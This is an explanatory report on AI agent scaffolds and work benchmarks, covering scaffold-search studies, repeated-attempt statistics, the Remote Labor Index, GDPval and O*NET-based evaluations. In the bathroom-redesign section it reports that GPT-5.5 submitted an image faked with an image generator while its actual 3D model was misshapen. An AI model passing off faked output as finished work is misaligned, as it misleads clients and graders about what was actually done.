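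That command isn't specific to any task, so the search had found a general-purpose improvement. But the search added only about 80 lines to Terminus-KIRA, a scaffold that people had built. With Opus 4.6, the revised scaffold solved 76.4% of the tasks and Terminus-KIRA solved 74.7%, a difference of less than two tasks out of 89. Lee and colleagues also used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score. They disclose this, and they checked the scaffold for text copied from particular tasks.

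Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, started with almost nothing, a scaffold whose only tool was a shell. Each round of their search has six steps:

1. Run the current scaffold at least twice on every task.
2. Convert the records of these runs to a standard format.
3. Compare the results with the predictions made in the previous round, and undo edits that didn't work.
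4. Have a model write a report on why each task succeeded or failed, and an overview of all the reports.
5. Have an agent edit the scaffold and predict which tasks each edit will fix and which it may break.
6. Save the new version so that later rounds can restore any file.

Ten rounds of edits took about 32 hours and raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. The model scored 71.9% in Codex, a scaffold designed by people. The agent correctly predicted about half of the tasks that its edits fixed, but only 11% of those they broke. Most of the gain came from the tools, the control code and a memory file of 12 lessons from earlier runs. Adding only the memory file to the original scaffold raised the score to 75.3%, while adding only the new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%.

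### Why repeated attempts can look like a better scaffold

A search of this kind attempts the same tasks many times, and repetition can raise a score even if the scaffold never improves. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and an agent always solves 50 of them, never solves 20, and has a 30% chance of solving each of the other 30. Its expected score on a single attempt is (50 + 30 × 0.3) / 100 = 59%.

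For each of the 30 uncertain tasks, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so the agent will solve about 75 of the 100 tasks at least once. If a developer revised the scaffold after every failure and counted each task as solved once any attempt passed, the score would rise by 16 points even if the revisions had no effect.

Picking the best version also inflates the score. In this example, chance moves the score by about 2.5 points from one run to the next. The best of ten equally good scaffolds will therefore score about 63% on average, then drop towards 59% when someone runs it again.

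Luck of this size is unlikely to explain all of Lin and colleagues' 7.3-point gain. Their finished scaffold also raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5 to 10 points, and none of those models was used in the search. But these runs used the same 89 tasks, so they don't show whether the scaffold is better in general or contains fixes remembered from those tasks.

### Four ways to spend five attempts

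Wang and colleagues compared scaffold revision with plain repetition on Terminal-Bench 2.1, giving each a budget of five attempts per task. They revised the scaffolds using Lin and colleagues' method, but switched off a component that searches outside sources for ideas. They averaged the scores over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Method | Use of the five attempts | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, solved at least once |
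|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | One attempt only | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | Each attempt builds on a summary of the last | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold evolution | One scaffold for all tasks, revised every round | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Per-task revision | A separate scaffold for each task, revised after every attempt | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

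Without tests, the model had to judge its own work. Making several independent attempts and choosing one added about four points, while scaffold evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt. It lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%, probably because the model could not reliably tell which revisions were improvements.

With tests, the fair comparison is in the last column, where parallel sampling leads scaffold evolution by three points, 82.0% to 79.0%. The pass@1 scores of 82.0% and 69.7% aren't comparable. Pass@1 normally means the success rate of a single attempt, but for parallel sampling Wang and colleagues used the tests to pick a successful attempt out of five, which is why its two scores are identical. Per-task revision did about as well as sequential refinement, so on these tasks revising the scaffold was no better than revising the answer.

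Wang and colleagues suggest that the games turned out differently from Terminal-Bench because they left much more room for improvement and rewarded specialised tools. Models already solve most of Terminal-Bench with a shell and a short prompt, and the remaining failures may come from the model.

The table also omits the main advantage of a shared scaffold, which is that after the search each new task needs only one attempt and no test. Its value depends on how well the scaffold does on new tasks, so Wang and colleagues split the benchmark, using 45 tasks to revise the scaffold, 10 to choose a version and 34 held-out tasks for the final test. The original and revised scaffolds both averaged 63.2%. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Doubling the number of rounds to ten didn't help Opus 4.6, which went from 63.3% to 63.0%.

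They blame overfitting, and some of the edits look like it. In per-task revision, the model wrote down which version of a program to install and exactly how to count the words in one dataset. These edits resemble Lao Mein's script, except that a model wrote them. But the edits to the shared scaffold were mostly general advice, such as producing output early and rechecking the requirements. With tests, scaffold evolution had gained only about two points even on the tasks used in its search, so there was little improvement to carry over.

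The held-out test is also small. One task is worth almost three points, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of two or three. Wang and colleagues ran each task once per round for five rounds, whereas Lin and colleagues ran each at least twice per round for ten rounds. The result is good evidence against a large improvement from a short search, but it doesn't rule out a small one from a longer search.

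Lin and colleagues got a similar result when they tested their scaffold on different tasks. After being revised only on Terminal-Bench, it scored 75.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 75.2% for the original, a difference of two tasks out of 500. It also used 12% fewer tokens, so the revision saved money without making the agent noticeably more capable.

### Evidence of transfer from Meta-Harness

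The best case for transfer comes from Lee and colleagues' other experiments. They searched for a scaffold that classifies text, using three datasets: criminal charges, diseases and chemical reactions. They then ran it on nine datasets not used in the search, covering subjects such as product reviews, news and banking questions. It averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the best scaffold designed by people and 69.6% for putting 32 solved examples in the prompt. The scaffold received labelled examples from each new dataset, but nobody rewrote its code.

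For mathematics, the search produced a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems. It sorts each question into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or other topics, and chooses examples differently for each. On 200 new olympiad-level problems, it raised scores by an average of 4.7 points across five models. Lee and colleagues call all five models held-out, although they had used one of them in the search. Without that model, the average gain is about five points. Most of the gain came from looking up examples at all, because a standard method of looking them up scored only 1.3 points lower.

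These scaffolds succeeded on held-out tasks, but each stayed within one kind of work. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, ran their own Meta-Harness search on the same three text datasets and found an assumption about the task hidden in apparently general code. Their scaffold chose a prompt according to the number and length of the possible labels. One prompt allowed several labels, which suits a court case with several charges, but the rule also selected it for banking questions, where only one label is correct. When a customer in the United States asked for a new card, the model gave two labels, one of them correct, and the answer counted as wrong.

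Kim and colleagues also tested whether a revised scaffold lets a model solve new tasks or just makes it more reliable on tasks that it could already solve sometimes. They ran each task up to 128 times. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts succeeded, the chance that *k* attempts chosen from them include a success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The average over all tasks estimates how much the agent can solve in *k* attempts.

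On the criminal-charge dataset, the revised scaffold raised the score of a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, by 25 points on a single attempt. With 64 attempts per case, the model solved 56 of the 100 cases at least once, compared with 53 under the original scaffold. With the revised scaffold, it also beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B by 16 points on one attempt, but fell behind when both had 11 or more. The revision therefore mainly made the model more reliable, which is valuable to a user who gets one answer and can't check it. It added little to the range of cases the model can handle.

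On three new datasets, the scaffold solved 6 to 11 percentage points fewer cases than the original over 64 attempts, although it did slightly better on a single attempt on two of them. The original scaffold chose new examples for every attempt, and this variety may have helped it over many attempts.

A revised scaffold can sometimes extend what a model can do. One of HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions asks about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the whole question as its second search and never found the producer's page in 128 attempts. A revised scaffold searched for a name it had found in the first step, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. The missing information was outside the model, so repeating the old scaffold could not have supplied it. Such cases were uncommon among the hard questions. Over 128 attempts, the two revised scaffolds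 solved 71% and 73% of these questions, and the original solved 71%.

### A ladder of scaffold strength

In all these searches, people still designed the process the model used to make improvements. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how much of that process they supplied in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* They asked agents to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about images. After each choice, a fixed program trained the model and returned its scores on eight tests, and the agent could then choose again, for ten rounds in all. Claude Code did this task under five conditions, ranging from an open prompt to a strict research procedure.

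| Scaffold | What it required | Rounds that tried a new kind of method | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | Choose data, train, test and revise | 27% | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Light, with a list of strategies | Consider the strategies | 43% | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Light, with research papers | Consult summaries of papers when useful | 38% | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Heavy, with its own research | Support each change with evidence and a hypothesis | 34% | 32.9 | 33.3 |
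| Heavy, with papers to adapt | Turn a published method into code in every round | 67% | 34.0 | 34.9 |

Agents completed nearly every round even with the open prompt, so carrying out the work was not the difficulty. The light scaffolds mostly changed what Claude Code wrote in its plans. It named more methods, but instead of using them it usually kept adjusting how many examples came from each source.

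Requiring the agent to adapt a published method changed what it ran. In the best session, which scored 34.9, it selected examples that the model found hard and then removed the hardest, which were likely to be faulty. However, the average score under this rule was only 0.3 points higher than under the open prompt, and sessions varied by more than that. The other heavy scaffold lowered the average, so stricter procedures don't reliably help.

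Claude Code had compiled the paper summaries itself, following instructions from Kang and colleagues. It could read the research and write the code, but didn't make full use of these abilities until a person required it to. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report the strength of a scaffold alongside the score. The strictest scaffold depended on a library of papers about choosing training data, so someone would have to prepare a new library for another kind of work. With the open prompt, which contained no advice from these papers, Claude Code averaged 33.7, slightly above the 33.3 and 33.2 of two published methods designed to choose training data.

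## Freelance projects from an online marketplace

The Remote Labor Index is much closer than games or bug fixes to the random sample of cognitive work that Greenblatt proposed. It has 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them for paying clients, in fields from architecture to sound editing. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, created it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, in which the best agent matched the freelancer's work on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3%.

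### Buying finished work

Upwork, a freelance marketplace, sorts its jobs into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues dropped those that didn't suit a standard test, which left 43 or 45 (the paper gives both numbers), and advertised a job in each of the rest. The freelancers they hired sold them past work, along with the client's brief and files, for an average of $41 a project. These 358 freelancers had done an average of 89 earlier Upwork jobs each. They supplied 550 projects, of which 207 passed the checks. The other projects in the test came from rarer kinds of work and from digital work that the team found online and got permission to use.

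Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that need a client or a team, such as tutoring and project management, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded desktop applications, because judges had to be able to open the work in a web browser, and most legal work, because of privacy. They left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects.

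The final index covers 23 categories, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, architecture, audio, web development, data analysis and translation. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. The longest took 450 hours and the most expensive cost $22,500. Freelancers reported these figures themselves. The average time matches the average for 275 Upwork jobs done by a random sample of 60 freelancers.

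### Redesigning a bathroom

In one project, a client wants a new bathroom and a furniture plan for a flat. The agent gets a scanned floor plan in metric units, a closer plan of the bathroom, photographs and some extra measurements. It must produce three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic images, a board showing the materials, and the 3D model used to make the images. It must also draw six furniture layouts in feet and inches, choose one, and add plans for its lighting, sockets, toilet and floors. The client also wants a clean technical drawing of the original plan. If the agent misreads the scan, the mistake will affect nearly everything else it produces.

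Judges compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as satisfying the brief equally well. If the freelancer's work has a minor flaw, judges overlook similar flaws in the agent's. Three judges vote on each project, and there is no partial credit. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

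The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost everything fails. Two people who each rejected a random 97% of projects would agree about 94% of the time by chance. As a better safeguard, Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every project the judges had passed. They also rechecked 50 projects for good work the judges had wrongly failed, and found none.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows three newer models' attempts at the bathroom project. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that it had faked with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no textures. Claude Fable 5 produced the best floor plan and 3D model of the three, but a client still would not accept the work.

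Catching the fake requires opening the 3D file, which is one reason the index still needs human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%.

### Scaffolds for pictures, sound and 3D models

Two of the six agents in the 2025 tests, Manus and ChatGPT agent, were finished products with their own scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in a scaffold from Scale AI that let it use a mouse, a keyboard and a shell. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran in the programming scaffold OpenHands, to which Mazeika and colleagues added tools for generating images, speech and video. GPT-5 ran in both scaffolds. It passed four projects in OpenHands and two in Scale AI's scaffold, too few to tell which suited it better.

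The team adapted the scaffolds to the kinds of files the projects need. Besides adding the media tools, they gave agents a list of file types that the judges could open, and they told Sonnet 4.5 to inspect its output with screenshots. But the scaffolds were still close to general-purpose, because the team didn't rewrite them for different professions. An agent got the same general instructions for a logo as for a floor plan, with no advice on how to design either.

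By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety had moved to stronger scaffolds. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, and gave both control of a full desktop with over 30 applications, such as Blender for 3D modelling and Audacity for sound editing. Agents had up to 24 hours per project, compared with a default of one hour in Scale AI's earlier scaffold. The spending limit rose from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

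The Center also added a critic, a second agent that opens the first agent's files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent revises its work until the critic approves it or the money runs out. The Center describes this as especially useful for the index, so it seems to have chosen the critic partly by its results on the same projects it uses for scoring. That could inflate the score a little. But the critic contains no answers to the projects, and checking work against a brief would be as useful for a legal contract as for a bathroom design.

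The choice of applications is more specific, because the Center picked them to cover every field in the index. But a freelancer's computer has similar software, and having a program such as Blender doesn't give someone the skills of an architect.

### From six projects to 99

The percentages below correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240. The November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

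| Published | Model or agent | Scaffold | Score | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | Its own | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Codex with desktop and critic | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code with desktop and critic | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code with desktop and critic | 15.8% | 38 |
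| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Not given in the table of scores | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Not given in the table of scores | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not given in the table of scores | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given in the table of scores | 41.3% | 99 |

Some reports give a slightly different figure for Fable 5, such as the 16.1% in Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026). 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

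The scaffold changed along with the model between October 2025 and July 2026, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects better models combined with better tools, more time and more money. The Center for AI Safety reports that the critic improves results but doesn't say by how much, and it didn't rerun an older model in the new scaffold. The July scores allow a cleaner comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which both ran in Claude Code with the same additions. Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects. Its spending limit was three times as high, but mainly because its tokens cost more.

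The cause of the jump from 17.9% to 41.3% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is harder to identify, because Anthropic's table doesn't give the scaffolds or budgets. Extra reasoning is an unlikely explanation, since Fable 5.2 ran at high effort while the other models ran at their highest available setting. A new scaffold may have contributed but probably didn't account for all 23 points, since the choice of scaffold changed most models' scores by less than four points on Han and colleagues' engineering projects.

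### Samples, frames and weights

The Remote Labor Index is a convenience sample, though a careful one, which means it consists of the projects the researchers could get. In a simple random sample, such as 240 jobs drawn by lottery from a list of every freelance job done last year, each job has the same chance of selection, so the agent's score would be a fair estimate of its success on the whole list. The Index instead contains work by people who answered an advertisement, still had their files, had the right to sell them and accepted the price. They also chose which projects to offer, and may have preferred the ones they were proud of.

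The sampling frame is the list from which a sample is drawn, so anything missing from it cannot be selected. Here the frame is roughly Upwork's categories minus the exclusions. Excluding a category such as writing can change the score substantially. If writing had made up a tenth of the index and the best agent had passed 80% of those projects, its October 2025 score would have been about 10% (0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 80%) instead of 2.5%.

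Other exclusions probably push the score the other way, because an agent that can draw a floor plan from a complete brief may do badly when it has to question a client. If the index represented 60% of freelance work, an agent scoring 41.3% could succeed on between 25% and 65% of all freelance work, depending on how it did on the missing 40%.

The headline score counts every project equally, so it measures how often an agent succeeds. Weighting projects by pay would instead measure the share of the total pay an agent could earn. The two measures can differ considerably, as the launch results show.

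| Agent, October 2025 | Share of projects | Pay for those projects | Share of total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |

All four agents scored lower by pay than by number of projects because they succeeded mostly on low-paying ones. GPT-5 passed one project fewer than Grok 4 but scored higher by pay. But a score weighted by pay would be very unstable. The $22,500 project accounts for 16% of the total pay, so an agent that completed only that project would score 16% by pay and 0.4% by number.

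Weighting by hours would probably have changed the July 2026 scores less. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer, and may even have been slightly higher. In programming, by contrast, longer tasks tend to be harder for models, so METR can summarise ability as a time horizon.

None of these weights reflects how common each kind of work is. Mazeika and colleagues advertised once per category, although they note that actual Upwork jobs include a larger share of software work. Anyone with each category's score and market share could correct the balance by using the shares as the weights *w*ₖ in the formula for S(*m*, *h*, *D*). But this wouldn't help with writing or tutoring, because nobody tested them.

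### The margin of error

Even a true random sample would contain somewhat easier or harder projects than average by luck. For a score *p* on *n* projects, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.413 and *n* = 240, this gives 0.062, or 6.2 percentage points, so the range is about 35% to 47.5%. If researchers drew many such samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the agent's true success rate on the population.

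The sample size is unclear. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, the official scores are based on 230 private projects, and the other ten projects are public. But Opus 4.8's score of 8.33% corresponds to 20 projects out of 240, and no whole number out of 230 gives that figure. The difference hardly matters, because the margin for Fable 5.2 would be 6.4 points with 230 projects.

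Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 20 points. If the two had been tested on separate random samples of projects, the margin of error for the difference would be about eight points, and it is probably smaller because they were tested on the same projects. Luck in the choice of projects therefore can't explain the lead. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by only one project, which is effectively a tie. Scale AI gives no margin of error for this index, whereas Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards for professional work, prints one beside each score, which makes such ties easy to see.

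The formula assumes random sampling, so the 6.2-point margin is at best a lower bound on the uncertainty about freelance work in general. It doesn't account for the judges' mistakes or the missing categories. Adding 1,000 projects from the same source would reduce the margin to less than three points, but the index would still include no writing projects.

### Two agents with the same average

An agent that scores about 40% may be much more likely to succeed on some projects than on others. For example, if ten kinds of work were equally common, a hypothetical agent that completed 40% of the projects of each kind would get the same score as one that completed every project of four kinds and none of the other six.

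| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on four kinds of work | 40% | 97% |
| Chance of success on the other six kinds | 40% | 2% |
| Average score | 40% | 40% |
| Projects solved at least once in three independent attempts | 78% | 44% |

Agent A can do some of every kind of task but is unreliable, so somebody has to check all its work. Lao Mein's worry about reach applies to Agent B, which can take over four kinds of work almost completely but is nearly useless for the rest. Allowing three attempts nearly doubles Agent A's range but barely extends Agent B's, so repeated runs would show which kind of agent produced a score.

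Scores by category would also help, but neither Mazeika and colleagues nor the Center for AI Safety gives them. They would be rough, because with 240 projects in 23 categories, a typical category has about ten. A score of four out of ten has a margin of error of plus or minus 30 percentage points.

The examples they do give look more like Agent B. In 2025, agents matched people at making sound effects for a retro game, separating a singer's voice from the music, designing adverts and writing code for interactive charts. They failed at most other projects, sometimes badly. One produced an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. In July 2026, the Center reported that models could finish some digital art and coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours, but still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game. Fable 5.2 succeeds at far more projects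 than those models did, but its overall score doesn't show whether it is competent in new fields or more reliable in the old ones.

### How close this comes to random cognitive work

The index meets Greenblatt's condition much better on breadth than on random selection. The projects weren't chosen at random, and even a random sample would have covered only self-contained digital jobs that one freelancer can finish alone. Most knowledge workers have continuing jobs that involve colleagues, shifting priorities and decisions not specified in a brief. Other benchmarks haven't filled this gap. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 benchmarks together cover 924 of 18,797 tasks in American occupations, though many of the missing tasks are physical.

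Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that scaffolds help only on the narrow tasks they were built for. The agents with published scaffolds had no hand-written workflows for particular kinds of job, and used the same tools for rings, adverts and floor plans. Most of the projects are also private, and none of their descriptions appear in web searches, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the freelancers' answers.

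Mazeika and colleagues make an argument much like Greenblatt's. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs they took next. The researchers argue that an AI that could do all current remote work without overfitting would probably share many of people's general mental skills, and could therefore learn new jobs as they appeared. But this argument depends on the AI succeeding at nearly all of that work. An agent that scores 41.3% could have many of those skills, or it could just be good at the kinds of digital work that companies train models to do.

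Results from an actual workplace suggest caution about generalising from freelance projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. This doesn't contradict the 41.3%, because one employer's tasks are a much narrower sample than the index and the standard is different. But Mazeika and colleagues made sure that every brief and its files contained all the information an agent needed, whereas an employee often has to work out what is missing and whom to ask.

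## Tasks drawn from occupations and from lists of mental abilities

The Remote Labor Index takes its projects from a freelance marketplace, so it leaves out most salaried work. Other researchers start from a list and build a test to cover it, using either official descriptions of what people do in their jobs or psychologists' accounts of the abilities people need for any job.

### OpenAI's 44 occupations

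To build *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. In each sector they looked for the five occupations with the highest total pay, provided the work was mostly digital. They took each occupation's tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had GPT-4o label each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, weighted by importance, frequency and relevance. This left 44 occupations, including software developers and audio technicians, that together earn $3 trillion a year.

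Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually with files, and the professional's finished product. At least three other people reviewed each task. The median task takes a professional four hours, and the longest takes 605 hours. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation.

In one task, the agent is the audio technician for a touring band and has to draw a one-page stage plan for the venues. The request specifies what each of the five musicians needs to hear, where the drummer's loudspeaker goes, and in which direction to number the loudspeakers.

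To score a model, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. This takes over an hour. Each model attempted every published task three times, and three professionals judged each attempt. The judges could sometimes guess which model had produced the work, because Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Pairs of judges agreed about 71% of the time.

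Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025, matching or beating the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. When GPT-5 lost, another group of experts most often rated its work acceptable but weaker, and rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic. The best models came close to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did poorly in some other sectors.

GDPval covers many professions, but it isn't a random sample of their work. Choosing occupations by total pay favours large and well-paid ones, and the experts chose which parts of their own work to turn into tasks. The published tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 tasks (14%) that O\*NET lists for these occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out work that depends on communicating with other people, extensive unwritten knowledge, private data or specialised company software.

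### AI models as judges

More recent scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which replaced the professionals with AI judges. It runs the 220 published tasks in its own scaffold, Stirrup, which gives every model a shell and web browsing. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a model has up to 250 turns and summarises its earlier work when its context window is 70% full. The instructions explain how to use the computer and submit files, but contain no advice on any profession. The company also uses Stirrup for its tests of business projects and 3D design, so it counts as a general-purpose scaffold.

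The 250-turn limit probably makes little difference. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used an average of 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5.

Three AI models from different companies share the judging, with one of them deciding each comparison. The results go into an Elo rating, a system from chess in which a lead of *d* points means an expected win rate of

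1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* rated Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The three are effectively tied, since each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points and Opus 5.5's nine-point lead over Muse Wonder Full corresponds to winning 51% of comparisons.

These ratings use another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as their reference point, so they don't compare models with people. An earlier version of the scale also rated professionals' work. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that in June 2026 this work rated about 1000 and GPT-5.5 rated 1531. By the Elo formula, the judges should have preferred GPT-5.5's work to a professional's over 95% of the time.

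That figure is somewhat doubtful because AI judges may not share professionals' standards. OpenAI's own automated judge agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other, but it was less reliable when judging work by strong OpenAI models. Using judges from several companies reduces favouritism towards one company's models, but all of the judges could still prefer AI work to human work.

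The ratings also differ from the results on freelance projects. Claude Fable 5.2 passed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 5.5 in the Remote Labor Index, but here its rating is 1830, slightly below that of Opus 5.5. The two benchmarks use different tasks and judges, and the freelance projects involve much more 3D modelling, sound and video. A model's lead on one broad sample of work may not carry over to another.

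### What a better prompt added

Patwardhan and colleagues also tested whether a better prompt would help GPT-5, which often lost because of obvious formatting errors. They told it to convert its documents and slides into images, look at every page and fix any problems before submitting. GPT-5 then inspected its work this way in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. The black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

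The new prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. The agent could also fetch web pages, and GPT-5 chose the best of four attempts, both of which may have contributed to the increase.

Checking a document before sending it is useful in almost any office job, so this change is mostly general-purpose. GPT-5 could already inspect images but usually didn't until told to. But Patwardhan and colleagues wrote the prompt after studying GPT-5's failures on this benchmark, and some lines are quite particular, such as a ban on a type of hyphen that displays badly on some computers. They didn't test the prompt on held-out occupations, so part of the five points may be specific to GDPval.

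### Workers' ratings of O\*NET tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered far more occupations by starting with all 18,786 tasks in O\*NET. GPT-4 picked out the 11,768 tasks (63%) on which a language model might cut the time a worker needs by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote six concrete examples of each task, each in about 150 words or less, and checked that every example needed only a written answer and included all the necessary information. The results so far cover 6,648 of the tasks.

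The researchers gave each example to five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Every model received the same prompt and had to answer in at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation first confirmed that the example was realistic and representative. They then rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would judge it, without knowing that AI had written it. A score of 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without changes.

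The models reached that standard 60% of the time. They matched an average worker 50% of the time and did better than one 27% of the time. The table shows eight of the 22 job families, including the highest and lowest.

| Job family | Usable without changes | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical staff | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
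| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% | 14.1 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Models did best at repair work because the study covers only the written part of a mechanic's job. Differences between job families may also reflect how strictly their workers judge. Still, the range is narrow, and models did no better in computing, for which companies train them intensively, than in most other fields. An agent that was excellent at a few kinds of work and useless at the rest would have produced a much wider range.

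Mertens and colleagues distinguish two ways in which AI might improve. In a "crashing wave", models go suddenly from failure to success on a narrow band of tasks. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually on nearly all tasks. The researchers found a rising tide. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person 90 minutes rose from about 60% to over 70%, with similar gains on shorter and longer tasks.

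These models had no tools, memory or profession-specific procedures, so their breadth can't have come from a task-specific scaffold. This is a serious problem for the view that language models succeed only where someone has built a scaffold for the task. But the study measures only whether an answer looks usable to someone who knows the job. Nobody followed the repair instructions, for example, to see whether they worked. The workers also picked tasks from a list for their occupation, so they may have favoured familiar ones. Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of the initial responses because of inattentive or implausible answers.

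The 60% also applies only to tasks that passed GPT-4's filter. If the same rate held for all 11,768 tasks that passed and models failed everything else, they would succeed on about 38% of O\*NET's tasks. Many of the excluded tasks are physical, so they don't count against a claim about cognitive work, but others may involve dealing with people, which is cognitive work.

Researchers can also use O\*NET to see where people are building task-specific scaffolds. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) compares "skills", the written procedures for agents that developers share on GitHub, with 17,951 O\*NET tasks in 748 occupations. The skills come mostly from technically sophisticated early adopters but span nearly the full range of occupations. An agent with a large enough library of them would resemble the hypothetical office agent with hundreds of workflows.

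### Ten faculties and 18 kinds of demand

Lists of occupations will always lag behind new kinds of work. If all work draws on a limited set of mental abilities, testing those may be enough. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind propose ten such abilities. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

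Their proposed test has three stages:

1. Give the system many held-out tasks, each aimed at one faculty, in varied formats and at varied levels of difficulty.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty.

The result is a profile of ten percentages. It could reveal rare but important failures that hardly affect a score on randomly sampled work. For example, an agent that couldn't learn anything new would get a low score for learning.

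This is only a plan so far, and Burnell and colleagues publish no scores for any model. They say that good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce. They expect a serious weakness in any faculty to cause failures in real work, but acknowledge that researchers still have to show how the faculties relate to real jobs. They therefore also want tests of actual work, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

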